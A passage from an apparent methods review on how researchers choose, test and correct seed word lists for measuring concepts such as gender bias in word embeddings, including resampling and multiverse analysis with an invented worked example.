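The accuracy scores are mostly close to 0.5. A third measure, the Embedding Coherence Test, scored slightly below 0.5 for gender, which would make the supposedly unbiased model the more biased one. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth acknowledge that they can't tell whether the metrics failed or the two models differ less than expected. The models were also trained differently, so a measured gap between them may not reflect a difference in bias. If a model's makers reduced its bias using word lists similar to the tested ones, a high accuracy score could partly reflect that similarity.

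Like other resampling methods, the robustness score can't detect an error present throughout the full seed list, because the curves necessarily meet at that list's score.

### Reliable lists that measure the wrong thing

A seed list could pass all five tests without containing any information about the intended concept. Suppose someone labels 50 very common words "pleasant" and 50 rare ones "unpleasant". Word frequency forms a direction in many embeddings, so the two poles would separate well. Held-out seeds would fall on the correct side, the slope against random words would be positive, and subsets would give nearly the same answer as the full list. PairDir would also be positive, because every difference would run from rare to common.

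If a newspaper mentions Hispanic surnames mostly in its baseball reports and Chinese surnames mostly in its business pages, the two lists of surnames will also form a stable direction. A researcher who used it to measure attitudes towards the two groups would instead be measuring the difference between sport and business coverage. Cronbach's alpha, which Du and colleagues used to check agreement among scores, has the same limit, because scores can agree without measuring the intended concept.

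A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If the seeds don't agree with one another, their average is a poor measure of any single concept. However, the seeds for a broad concept such as social class may legitimately include words for wealth, education and manners that agree only loosely.

### Comparisons with surveys and readers

Seed sets are usually tested against an outside standard of human ratings. *Semantic projection* (2018) compared directions built from antonyms with ratings of objects in 52 category-feature pairs. The median correlation was 0.47. It fell to 0.18 with only the seeds for the "more" end, and to 0 with only those for the "less" end. In these tests the contrast between the poles predicted human judgement, and the seeds at one pole may agree with each other without predicting it well.

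Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, compared embeddings with beliefs about 57 kinds of people, such as "judge", "thug" and "child". They recruited 247 people online and had 15 of them rate each kind on 17 dimensions: goodness, strength, activity, age, gender, five racial or ethnic groups, and seven institutions, such as family and medicine. Respondents estimated, for instance, that about 42% of thugs are Black.

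Embedding scores matched the survey closely on average, but much better for gender than for race. Joseph and Morgan found that the dimension being measured affected accuracy more than the method of measuring it, including the choice of seed list. Researchers choosing between reasonable lists for gender can therefore worry somewhat less about which one they use. The finding also means that a list's success for gender is no evidence that a similar list, such as one of first names, will work for race. A low correlation for race could mean either that the seeds are poor or that the text doesn't contain the beliefs people report in a survey.

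Accuracy was also higher for beliefs that were extreme and widely shared. Placing "thug" and "judge" correctly on a scale from bad to good is therefore an easy test for a seed list. Validation should include words near the middle, especially if the researcher plans to interpret small differences.

Survey ratings are the wrong standard for some questions. If a study asks whether newspapers portray a minority more negatively than the public sees it, a gap between the embedding and the survey could be the finding rather than an error. Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, therefore distinguish three kinds of validity. Statistical validity concerns a measure's internal behaviour, and they cite Bias Silhouette Analysis as one test of it. Predictive validity is agreement with outside facts, such as the share of women in an occupation. Semantic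 validity is agreement with what readers understand from the text.

They tested semantic validity with an experiment. Because nobody can read a whole corpus (theirs came from a study of 697,913 news articles), they selected packages of sentences they expected to convey particular stereotypes about a group. They removed every other mention of the group from the corpus, inserted one package at a time and measured the resulting associations. A large sample of people then read shorter versions of the packages and answered questions about how the sentences portrayed the group. The readers' impressions were consistent with the embedding scores across the experimental conditions.

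This is better evidence than a correlation with a survey, because the experimenters controlled what the text said about the group. Müller and colleagues limit their conclusion to the application they tested. The experiment also does not show whether scores from a different seed list would have matched the readers' answers equally well. A researcher could test this by keeping the packages and the readers' answers and recomputing only the embedding scores with each competing list.

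### Choosing and testing with the same score

Boutyline and Johnston also used PairDir to improve seed lists. They identified "delicate" as the weak word in the hardness list, tried roughly 100,000 other words in its place, and then looked through the 100 with the highest scores for one that fitted the concept. This last step guards against absurd choices, but the new list's PairDir score is no longer evidence of its quality, because the new word was selected for raising it. Some words will score well by luck or because they share an error with the existing seeds.

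If a researcher uses human ratings to choose among seed lists, the same ratings will tend to overstate how well the chosen list performs. Suppose 20 seed lists all have a true correlation of 0.5 with some concept, and a researcher compares each with ratings of 57 words. The standard error of each correlation is about 0.1, so if the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would appear to have a correlation of about 0.69. The real exaggeration would be smaller, because the lists are all compared with the same ratings and their errors are partly shared. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* uses ratings to help build the direction itself, and ratings used this way cannot also validate the direction.

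A seed set should be tested on evidence that was not used to choose it. A researcher can choose seeds with half of the rated words and report the correlation for the other half, or choose them by PairDir and validate them only with ratings. Testing the final list in a second embedding also helps if that embedding was trained on different text. The researcher should also report the original list's score and the number of alternatives tried, because a PairDir of 0.23 is better evidence when it comes from the first list tried than when it comes from the best of 100,000.

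## Ways to make a direction depend less on its seeds

Because a seed set contains a limited number of words, a small change to the list can move a score even when the set passes its tests. *Guilt by Association* (2026) scores 124 stereotyped concepts for gender using plain averages over five female and five male seeds. All 124 fall on the side that the stereotype predicts, but the closest concept on each side is only 0.003 from zero. Replacing one female seed with another whose cosine with the female-side concept closest to zero is 0.016 lower would move that concept to the male side.

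Using more independent seeds would reduce this variance, and matching the poles on word frequency would remove one shared error, but suitable words do not always exist. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make better use of the seeds they have or to correct the direction with human ratings.

### Adding each seed's neighbours

An and colleagues start each SemAxis axis from a single antonym pair, then replace each word's vector with the average of that word and its nearest neighbours in the embedding. To test this, they matched each of ten positive words with each of ten negative ones and used the resulting 100 pairs to separate positive from negative words in the Google News embedding. Their measure, the AUC, is the percentage chance that a positive word scores above a negative one, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

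| Seeds | AUC |
|---|---|
| One pair, average of 100 | 78.2 |
| Best single pair (good–bad) | 92.4 |
| Worst single pair (happy–evil) | 67.2 |
| One pair plus ten neighbours of each word, average of 100 | 80.6 |
| All ten positive and all ten negative words | 92.2 |
| Most extreme words in the ANEW rating lexicon | 77.8 |
| Most extreme words in the LabMT rating lexicon | 67.5 |

Adding neighbours raised the average by 2.4 points and the minimum from 67.2 to about 71. Using all the hand-picked words raised the average by 14 points, although both methods use about 20 words in total. Neighbours probably help less because they share some of the seed's quirks, which is partly why they are near it. Averaging them removes some of the noise in the seed's vector but keeps most of what made the seed a good or bad choice. Ninety of the 100 pairs are mismatched, as happy–evil is, so the range for sensible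 pairs is probably narrower. The two lexicon rows show the risk of choosing seeds only because people gave them extreme ratings.

Neighbours can also belong to the opposite pole. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in a GloVe embedding, and two of them, "cheaper" and "inexpensive", mean the opposite. The other three are "pricey", "costly" and "overpriced".

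The earlier formula for the stability of a direction shows how much this matters. If a share $f$ of the words in each set belong at the other pole, the concept's part of the direction shrinks by a factor of $1-2f$, and its squared length by the square of that. A set of $n$ words is then only as good as

$$n\,(1-2f)^2$$

correctly placed ones. For "expensive" and its five neighbours, $n$ is 6 and $f$ is one third, which gives 0.67. If the other pole is equally contaminated, the expanded direction is less stable than one built from the original pair alone, even if every added word has independent quirks.

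A dictionary can prevent this. Lucy and colleagues show, with the example of "green" and "red", that neighbours can also bring in the wrong sense. They take synonyms from WordNet instead and get an average of 9.6 adjectives per pole. Mrkšić and colleagues alter the embedding itself. Using 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from two lexicons, they push antonyms apart until their cosine is zero or less, pull synonyms together, and penalise changes to each word's original neighbourhood. Afterwards the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

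The altered vectors have a drawback for measurement because they reflect which words the lexicon lists as opposites as well as how words are used in the corpus. A researcher could use them only to find neighbours, then build the direction from the original vectors.

### Dropping and reweighting seeds

Pruning means removing the seeds that agree least with the rest, such as delicate–dense in the hardness list that text2map tests. It lowers variance if the odd seed is simply noisy, with more than about twice the variance of the others. Weighting each seed by the inverse of its variance is the best scheme if the quirks are independent, but it gains little over pruning. With nine seeds of variance $t$ and a tenth of variance $4t$, the weighted average has a variance of $0.108t$, compared with $0.111t$ after dropping the tenth. Weighting also requires an estimate of each seed's variance, which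 is hard to get from a short list.

Pruning fails when most of the seeds share an error. In the invented example of pleasantness and schools, suppose that words from graduation speeches replace two of the three pleasant seeds. The pair differences are now (7, 0), (6, 6) and (5, 6), where the second coordinate is closeness to schools. The first pair, love–agony, is the only clean one, but it is the least similar to the others. Removing it makes the list look more consistent, raising PairDir, the average cosine between pair differences, from 0.78 to nearly 1. But it makes the direction worse, moving the score of "exam" from 0.34 to 0.55, further from the −0.24 that the clean list gave.

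Robust averages have the same limit. Taking the median of each coordinate instead of the mean stops one extreme seed from moving the result far, but doesn't help if most of the seeds are skewed the same way. The median is also less precise when no seeds are extreme. If coordinates are normally distributed and the list is long, a median has about 57% more variance than a mean, so the median of 50 seeds is about as noisy as the mean of 32.

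### Means, principal components and unwanted directions

Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, review how social scientists turn seed words into directions. They expect three methods to give similar results: subtracting the mean of one pole from the mean of the other, averaging the differences between paired seeds, and taking the first principal component of those differences. They advise researchers to check whether their findings depend on the choice of method.

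The principal component $g$ is also an average of the pair differences $o_i$, but a weighted one:

$$g\ \propto\ \sum_i (o_i\cdot g)\,o_i .$$

Each pair's weight is the dot product of its difference with the component, so pairs whose differences point the same way as most of the others count for more. If the differences all have the same length and the same positive cosine with one another, the weights are equal and the component is the mean. Otherwise the method acts like mild pruning and has the same weakness. In the example with two contaminated pairs, "exam" scores 0.34 with the plain mean and 0.39 with the principal component, which is further from the right answer. Long differences also get more weight, although Stoltz and colleagues avoid this by standardising each difference first. The principal component does, however, provide a check on whether one direction is enough to describe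 the pairs.

For concepts with more than two poles, the review describes "N-directions", which subtract the average of all the other classes from the class of interest. This cancels whatever all the classes share, just as subtracting one pole from the other does. Stoltz and colleagues built an N-direction for each of the five senses, using four to six seeds each, and tested it on 80 words that people associate strongly with that sense. Between 84.5% (touch) and 100% (hearing and smell) of the words scored in the top 30% of the vocabulary, compared with 30% expected by chance. However, these words had extreme ratings, and the test used one seed list per sense.

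"Rejection" is the only procedure in the review meant to correct a known error that the seeds share. The researcher builds a second direction for the unwanted property and removes the component along it, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with gender. For example, if a gender direction also reflects family life, a researcher could subtract its family component.

The correction depends on a second seed list, which has its own errors. If the estimated family direction has a cosine of $\rho$ with the true one, removing it leaves a share $1-\rho^2$ of the original error along the true direction. In the earlier illustration, a direction from ten seeds per pole had a cosine of 0.75 with its target, which would leave 44% of the error. Rejection also removes any part of the concept that lies along the second direction. And an unwanted property may not lie along a single direction. Stoltz and colleagues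 cite Gonen and Goldberg, who found that the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words in an embedding still formed separate clusters after the gender direction was removed.

### Correcting seeds with human ratings

Katrin Erk and Marianna Apidianaki add information from outside the seed list in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*. They look for a direction $f$ that stays close to the seed direction and also puts rated words where people put them. With $v_i$ for the vector of a rated word and $y_i$ for its average human rating, the first part of their objective is

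$$J_f=\sum_i\bigl(v_i\cdot f-c\,y_i-b\bigr)^2 .$$

The constants $c$ and $b$ convert ratings into positions along the direction, and the fitting procedure chooses them along with $f$. The second part penalises the angle between $f$ and the seed direction $d$, and a weight $\alpha$ combines the two:

$$J=\alpha J_f+(1-\alpha)\bigl(1-\cos(d,f)\bigr).$$

The best version also adds the seeds to the rated words and gives them artificial ratings just beyond the highest and lowest real ones. For GloVe vectors, it used $\alpha=0.05$, but the ratings may have had more than 5% of the influence because $J_f$ is a sum of squares with no upper limit, while the seed penalty can't exceed 2.

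The ratings of objects came from the study that introduced semantic projection. They cover properties such as size, danger, cost and gender across nine categories, such as animals, clothing and cities, most with about 50 items. For style, Erk and Apidianaki used 1,274 words rated for formality and 1,160 rated for complexity. Each property had five seed pairs, including winner–recipient for formality and work–employment for complexity. They fitted each direction on four-fifths of the words and tested it on the rest. The score is the share of word pairs that the direction orders the same way as the raters did.

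| What people rated | Seeds only | Ratings only | Seeds and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, average over properties | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Sports by speed | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Animals by intelligence | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Animals by danger | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| First names by gender | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Complexity of words | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Formality of words | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

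The combined method beat the seeds alone for all 50 combinations of category and property. The gain averaged 27.3 points in the fifth of combinations where the seeds did worst, but only 1.7 points in the fifth where they did best. For formality and complexity in GloVe, where the seeds worked fairly well, the combined method was slightly worse than the seeds alone.

For example, in a test with 13 animals, people ranked the bee smallest and the ant second smallest. The seed direction ranked the bee seventh and the ant eleventh, while the corrected direction ranked them second and sixth.

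These scores exaggerate the gain, however, because they count comparisons between a test word and a training word as well as those between two test words. Suppose a direction reproduces the training ratings perfectly but puts every test word in the middle, so it gives no information about how the test words differ. It would still get about 75% of the comparisons between a training word and a test word right, because a training word from the top half actually ranks above a random test word about 75% of the time. With 40 training words and 10 test words, its overall score would be about 0.72. The 0.80 in the table is not far above that, and much of the 27.3-point gain could also come from reproducing the training ratings.

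*Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (Neu, Dillon and Erk, 2025) gives the figures for pairs of test words only. Seeds alone ordered 62.9% of these pairs correctly, and seeds with ratings ordered 70.1%. This 7.2-point gain is less than half the 16-point gain in the table. The predicted ratings also remained rough. The ratings are in standard deviations, so guessing the average for every word gives a mean squared error of 1. Seeds with ratings had a median error of 0.7 with GloVe, and about 2 with the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

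### Axes that need no seeds

Ratings alone gave results close to chance in that experiment. Erk and Apidianaki blame overfitting, since 300 dimensions are enough to fit about 50 ratings perfectly. They confirmed this by shuffling the ratings among the words and still getting a perfect fit.

The objective may also be part of the problem. $J_f$ is zero for any ratings when $f$, $c$ and $b$ are all zero, and a negative $c$ allows $f$ to point backwards. The seed penalty prevents both by fixing which way $f$ points.

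Neu, Dillon and Erk replace the squared error with a ranking loss. For each sampled pair of words $(a,b)$ in which people rated $b$ clearly higher, the direction should score $b$ higher by at least a margin $\delta$:

$$J_r=\sum_{(a,b)}\max\bigl(0,\ \delta-(v_b-v_a)\cdot f\bigr).$$

The ranking loss is high for a zero vector or a backwards direction, so no seeds are necessary. On the object ratings, it ordered 70.3% of test pairs correctly, essentially the same as when seeds and ratings were used together.

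In *Rating-based property axes*, Neu, Dillon and Erk then tried a larger collection of 1,200 nouns that people had rated on six aspects of animacy, such as being alive, being able to think and being likely to move. Without seeds, the ranking loss ordered 78.3% of test pairs correctly, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.79 with the ratings. The squared-error method, also without seeds, ordered 51.6% of pairs correctly and had an average correlation of 0.05. The training set had about 960 nouns for 300 dimensions, so overfitting to a few words is unlikely to explain that failure, and the flaw in the objective is a more likely cause.

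If fitting with the ranking loss starts from zero, each step adds a multiple of $v_b-v_a$ for pairs that do not yet meet the margin. The finished axis is then a weighted sum of differences between the vectors of higher-rated and lower-rated words. In effect, the hundreds of rated words are the seeds, and people's ratings determine which words belong nearer to which pole.

### The choices that come with ratings

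Word ratings depend on who the raters are and what they are asked, and these choices can matter as much as the choice of seeds. Neu and colleagues found this when they studied agentivity, roughly how far a verb describes something its subject actively does. An earlier study had asked people to what extent a verb describes something "actively or intentionally done". On a scale from 0 to 6, "snore" got 0.42 and "stumble" 0.55. A seed direction that included "he", "she" and "you" scored both verbs comparatively high, because their subject is usually a person. The ratings and the seed direction measure different concepts, and neither is wrong.

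The six animacy ratings differ just as much in how well they predict people's judgments. Neu and colleagues used each axis to predict whether people accept phrases such as "the frozen lake" and reject ones such as "the played child". On their measure of predictive accuracy, the axis for movement improved on a baseline by 445 points, and the axis for having goals by only 74. A researcher studying animacy with only the movement ratings would have reached a very different conclusion from one with only the goal ratings.

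Ratings can also be unreliable. For telicity (whether a verb describes an event with a natural end), Neu and colleagues estimated a test–retest correlation of 0.51 for ratings and 0.89 for a seed direction. The interval for the ratings ran from −0.29 to 0.96, so this is weak evidence by itself. But in a separate dataset, 39% of verbs got different telicity ratings in different sentences, which suggests that people struggle to rate such verbs in isolation. The seed direction also predicted the phrases better than the ratings did, but this is less convincing because the researchers had chosen its seeds to fit those same judgements.

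An axis also works less well on words unlike the rated ones. The animacy axes were fitted on nouns, and when Neu and colleagues applied them to verbs, the highest-scoring words included "soldier", "marshal" and "rat", which are only occasionally used as verbs.

Erk and Apidianaki point out that raters may have social biases of their own, which is a more basic objection to using human ratings in studies of stereotypes. If a researcher fitted a gender direction to people's ratings of professions and then used it to measure stereotypes in newspapers, some of the measured stereotype would come from the raters. Erk and Apidianaki recommend their method for cognitive science, where researchers study human judgements themselves.

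### What each method corrects

| Method | What it needs | Effect on variance | Effect on shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | An embedding | Slightly lower, or higher if opposites get in | Copies the original seed's error and may add other senses |
| Synonyms from a dictionary | A lexicon that covers the concept | Lower if the synonyms differ in their quirks | Avoids opposites, but keeps errors common to the synonyms |
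| Pruning, robust means, principal component | Several seeds or pairs, mostly sound | Lower if the odd words are the noisy ones | None, or worse if most seeds share the error |
| Rejection | Seeds for the unwanted property | Adds the variance of a second list | Lower for the named property only |
| Seeds with ratings | Ratings for some words | Probably lower, but untested across seed lists | Lower where the ratings are sound; adds the raters' errors |
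| Ratings alone | Ratings, preferably for hundreds of words | Depends on the rated words instead of the seeds | Replaces the seeds' error with that of the raters and the question |

Ratings are the best option when people's judgement is the standard for the concept, as with the size of animals. For other concepts, a researcher can still add dictionary synonyms and use rejection to correct an error she can identify.

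Each of these methods produces a single direction, which can look more definitive than it is. Erk and Apidianaki used one seed list per property, so their results show that ratings improve the ordering of words, but not that two researchers with different seeds would get the same corrected direction. Anyone who uses an improved direction should still rebuild it from other defensible seeds or other rated words and report how much the results change.

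## Reporting seed-set variance by resampling and multiverse analysis

Rebuilding a direction from other seeds produces many results, which researchers have to summarise. The p-value usually reported with a WEAT can't do this, because its permutation test only rearranges target words that the researcher has already chosen. Antoniak and Mimno found that some bias studies run such tests, but point out that these tests do not account for other seeds.

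### What the permutation test leaves out

A small p-value means the two target sets differ on this particular direction by more than random splits of the same words usually do. If the pleasant seeds skew towards school-related words and $T_1$ contains more school words than $T_2$, the p-value will be tiny. The difference is real, but it is partly a difference in how strongly the two sets are associated with school.

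The permutation test uses only average cosines, so its result doesn't reflect how much a score depends on any one seed word. In an example from Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, the word "he" has cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 with the two words in $A$, and 0.2 and 0.1 with the two in $B$, so its score is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. With scores of 0.3 for "man", −0.3 for "she" and −0.6 for "woman", the effect size is about 1.9. If the first two cosines were 0.95 and 0.35 instead, their mean would still be 0.65, so the score, the effect size and the p-value would stay the same. But removing the first word in $A$ would then lower the score of "he" from 0.5 to 0.2, whereas with the original cosines it would raise the score to 0.55.

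A large p-value is no more informative about the seeds than a small one. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes that a WEAT can confirm a stereotype but can't prove that none exists. The test is also one-sided. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) explains that a p-value above 0.95 with a negative effect size means the association would be significant if the two target sets were swapped.

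### Bootstrapping seeds or pairs

To measure seed-set variance, a researcher has to change the seeds and recompute the result. The bootstrap does this with the existing list:

1. From the $n$ seeds at one pole, draw $n$ at random with replacement, so that some words appear more than once and others not at all. Do the same at the other pole.
2. Build the direction from the drawn words and recompute the result that the paper reports, such as an effect size.
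3. Repeat about 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling treats the seeds as a random sample from an unlimited pool of similar words. This assumption is reasonable for adjectives from a large lexicon but less so for "she" and "he", because English has few other pronouns a researcher could have drawn.

If the seeds form matched pairs, the researcher should resample whole pairs, because what "mother" and "father" have in common cancels only when both are drawn. If partners share 70% of their deviations, as singulars and plurals roughly do, drawing the two poles separately makes the variance look more than three times as large as it is.

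Bootstrapping is less accurate for short seed lists. The bootstrap variance of an average is $(n-1)/n$ times what it should be, which makes it 20% too small for five seeds. Repeated words also make each resampled direction noisier than the original. In the earlier illustration with ten seeds per pole, the direction's squared length would rise from about 0.36 to 0.50, which pulls cosine scores, and so the whole interval, about 15% closer to zero. The WEAT word score avoids this because it does not rescale the direction, but the WEAT effect size also shrinks because the extra noise widens the spread of scores in its denominator.

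### Leaving out one seed at a time

In a leave-one-out analysis, the researcher leaves out one seed or pair at a time, recomputes the final result each time, and reports the largest change and the seed or pair that caused it.

This needs no assumption about a pool of words, because it is a search for influential seeds. Its range is not a margin of error, however. For a plain average, the spread of the leave-one-out results is smaller than the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt n/(n-1)$, so with 25 seeds it is only about a fifth as large. The jackknife formula makes the correction:

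$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\theta_{(i)}-\bar\theta\bigr)^2}.$$

Here $\theta_{(i)}$ is the result without seed $i$, and $\bar\theta$ is the average of these results. Used this way, the method assumes the same unlimited pool as the bootstrap.

### Random subsets

An early case of seed resampling comes from Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*. Their program, SentProp, scores how positive a word is within one community or period. It links each word to its nearest neighbours in an embedding, then starts random walks from the positive and the negative seeds and compares how often each kind of walk reaches the word. Hamilton and colleagues wanted to know how far the scores reflected accidents of the corpus that happened to involve the seeds. They therefore did the following:

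1. Draw 7 of the 10 positive seeds and 7 of the 10 negative seeds, without replacement.
2. Run the whole procedure and record every word's score.
3. Repeat 50 times and report the standard deviation of each word's scores.

For example, they used these standard deviations to show how confident one can be that "soft" is more positive in one Reddit community than in another.

Hamilton and colleagues call this a bootstrap, but subsets of a short list overlap heavily, so their results vary too little. For an average of $m$ seeds drawn from a list of $n$ with variance $s^2$, the variance is

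$$\frac{s^2}{m}\left(1-\frac mn\right),$$

while the average of a whole new list of $n$ words from the same source would have a variance of $s^2/n$. To get from the first to the second, multiply the standard deviation by $\sqrt{m/(n-m)}$. With 7 words out of 10 the factor is about 1.5, so the error bars should be roughly half as long again. The figure is only approximate for SentProp, whose random walks do more than average the seeds. Subsets of exactly half the list need no correction.

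Resampling subsets of seed words works better when the pool is large. If a lexicon has 1,000 suitable words and a study uses 25, drawing many sets of 25 shows directly how much the study's result depends on the draw. The spread of results describes only draws from that lexicon. Kozlowski and colleagues' random selections of rich–poor pairs were similar, although selections that include nearly all 42 pairs can differ very little.

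### Whole lists

The last procedure replaces the entire list:

1. Write down a definition of the concept and collect lists that fit it, preferably from different kinds of source.
2. Recompute the final result with each list, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Report every result next to the name of its list.

The implied population is the set of seed lists that competent researchers might have used. Unlike the other three procedures, this one can reveal an error that affects a whole list.

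*Generating Sentiment Lexicons for German Twitter* (2016), an early example, translated two published English seed lists into German and compared them with other lists as starting points for several programs that build sentiment dictionaries. Most of the dictionary-based programs did best with one of two lists. Their scores were very close to those of the same lists without expansion, so the choice of seeds determined much of the result.

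The drawback is that few lists exist for most concepts. If results from different lists are normally distributed, four lists give a 95% interval for the standard deviation of those results that runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. Printing all four results is more informative than reporting the estimated standard deviation alone.

Researchers also resample the corpus to measure how much results depend on which documents it contains. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno drew documents with replacement and retrained the embedding on each new collection. In some cases, a word's ten nearest neighbours in one embedding included none of its ten nearest in another. Averaging over many resampled collections gave stable similarities, and they recommend it especially for small corpora. Because the seeds stay the same throughout, this method doesn't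 address variance from the choice of seeds. A study of a small archive needs to resample both the documents and the seeds, and to report the two spreads separately.

| What the researcher resamples | Population it assumes | What the spread leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds or pairs, with replacement | An unlimited pool of words like those on the list | Errors common to the list |
| One seed at a time | None, unless converted to a standard error | Groups of seeds with the same fault |
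| Subsets of a pool | The pool | Errors common to the pool |
| Whole lists | Lists that researchers might defend | Errors common to all the lists |
| Documents | Texts that the same authors might have written | The choice of seeds |

### From seed lists to a multiverse

The seed list is only one of the choices that a researcher could reasonably have made differently. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) ran the WEAT with several corpora, embedding methods, languages and similarity measures. According to Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's summary, replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance made little difference, but the measured bias varied greatly between embedding models. Mirzaev and Schulte (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, found that the value of Bolukbasi and colleagues' bias metric was unstable across training settings. They suggest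 that the metric may still be usable for ranking corpora if all the embeddings are trained with the same settings.

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of such choices, each called a specification, and reports all the results. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for several disciplines, describes how to set up the analysis. The researcher lists the choices and the options for each, removes combinations that make no sense, registers the plan in advance, runs the rest, and plots and interprets the results.

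Short and colleagues distinguish two standards for including an option in a multiverse analysis. An option is defensible if reviewers would accept it as the only one used in a study. Two options are equivalent if they are interchangeable ways of answering the same question by a criterion stated in advance, such as measuring the same concept or being equally precise. A multiverse of defensible options shows how much published practice could vary, while one limited to equivalent options tests whether a single claim is robust.

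For seed words, the standards might apply like this:

| Choice | Options that are probably equivalent | Options that need a separate analysis or should go |
|---|---|---|
| Seed list | Two lists of general words for women and men | A list of stereotypically female jobs |
| Exclusions | Minimum counts of 5 and 10 | Keeping a seed that mostly has another meaning in the corpus |
| Pairing | A principal component with natural pairs, and a difference of means | Shuffled gender pairs |
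| Scoring rule | Cosine and dot product, if the question concerns only the direction of an association | A score known to have a large frequency error, if a corrected version exists |
| Embedding | Word2vec and GloVe trained on the corpus under study | An embedding of a different corpus |

Some combinations are redundant. For example, a multiverse that crosses three pairings with a plain difference of means counts the same result three times. Other combinations can't run, for instance because too few seeds occur in the corpus. Van der Togt and colleagues had such a gap when some seeds were missing from their embeddings. The report should include the number of combinations that failed to run.

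*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varies a word list, among other choices, in reanalysing a study of whether news outlets write more about China if their country trades more with it. The original study counted an article as covering China if it contained "chinese", "china", "beijing" or "shanghai". Linde and colleagues also tried only "chinese" and "china", and varied five other choices, for a total of 144 combinations. All the estimates were positive, as in the original study, and about two-thirds were larger than the original. Intervals that included zero came almost entirely from combinations that used exports to measure trade and required at least ten keyword matches per article.

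The result is robust, but the two keyword lists are a weak test because one contains the other. Linde and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found 37 dictionaries for measuring sentiment in news articles. Switching dictionaries could change both the size and the direction of a finding.

### A worked example with 24 specifications

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a newspaper associates men more with science than with the arts. She has fixed lists of science and arts words, four lists of gendered seeds, three scoring rules and two embeddings of the newspaper. The scoring rules are the WEAT word score, the dot product of the unnormalised word vector with the difference of pole means, and the neighbour measure that Zhang and colleagues used. She converts each result to an effect size to put them all on the same scale. Positive values mean science is closer to the male pole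 than the arts are. All the numbers are invented.

| Seed list | WEAT, word2vec | WEAT, GloVe | Dot product, word2vec | Dot product, GloVe | Neighbours, word2vec | Neighbours, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General nouns | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Pronouns | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| First names | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Relatives | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

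The median is 0.48, the results range from −0.10 to 0.70, and 21 of the 24 are positive. A specification curve shows where the differences come from. The upper part of the chart plots the 24 results from lowest to highest, each with its interval. The lower part has a row for every option, with a mark under each result that used it. In this example, the six lowest results would all have a mark in the row for relatives. Of the six highest, five would use word2vec and none would use the neighbour measure.

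Because every option occurs with every other, the variance divides neatly among the choices. Let $\bar y_i$ be the average of the six results for list $i$, and $\bar y$ the average of all 24, which is 0.40. The variance due to the list is

$$V_{\text{list}}=\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}(\bar y_i-\bar y)^2 .$$

The list averages are 0.60, 0.52, 0.49 and −0.01, and their variance is 0.0577. The total variance of the 24 results is 0.0677, so the choice of list accounts for 85% of it. The middle column below shows the same calculation for the other choices. "Combinations" is the variance that no single choice explains, such as that from the unusually large gap between the two embeddings for first names.

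| Source of variance | Share, all four lists | Share without the relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Seed list | 85% | 15% |
| Scoring rule | 7% | 42% |
| Embedding | 4% | 25% |
| Combinations | 4% | 19% |

Without the relatives, the 18 remaining results are all positive, with a median of 0.55 and a range of 0.23 to 0.70. The scoring rule is now the largest source of variance. A statement such as "the seed list explains 85% of the variance" therefore applies to the options in this multiverse, not to seed lists in general.

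Suppose that bootstrapping the seeds within each list gives a standard error of about 0.10 for that list's average. Two lists drawn from the same pool of words would then typically differ by about 0.14. The averages for nouns, pronouns and names are well within that distance of one another, but the average for relatives is at least 0.50 below all of them. Chance in the choice of words is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The list of relatives probably measures something partly different, perhaps because the newspaper's profiles of artists often mention their fathers.

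Whether to keep the relatives depends on the definition of the concept, which the researcher should have written down before she saw the table. If she excludes them after seeing it, she should report the results with and without them.

### Analyses that answer different questions

The example also illustrates a common criticism of multiverse analysis. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, argue that a multiverse can't settle a research question if its analyses estimate different quantities. Different questions can have different answers, so the spread of results mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the question. They cite a dispute in political science over a very large multiverse with widely varying results. A critic, Katrin Auspurg, chose one clear quantity to estimate and found that many of the models were unjustified for estimating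 it and had produced much of the variation.

One reply is to run separate analyses, as Linde and colleagues did in another case study, where two statistical models estimated different quantities. A researcher could likewise run one multiverse for general words for women and another for words about mothers and aunts. Rohrer and colleagues also accept mixed questions when the purpose is to criticise a body of research. If scholars use lists of nouns, relatives and stereotyped jobs under the one label "female", a multiverse that includes them all shows how much results vary under that label, but it can't estimate how strongly the newspaper associates science with men.

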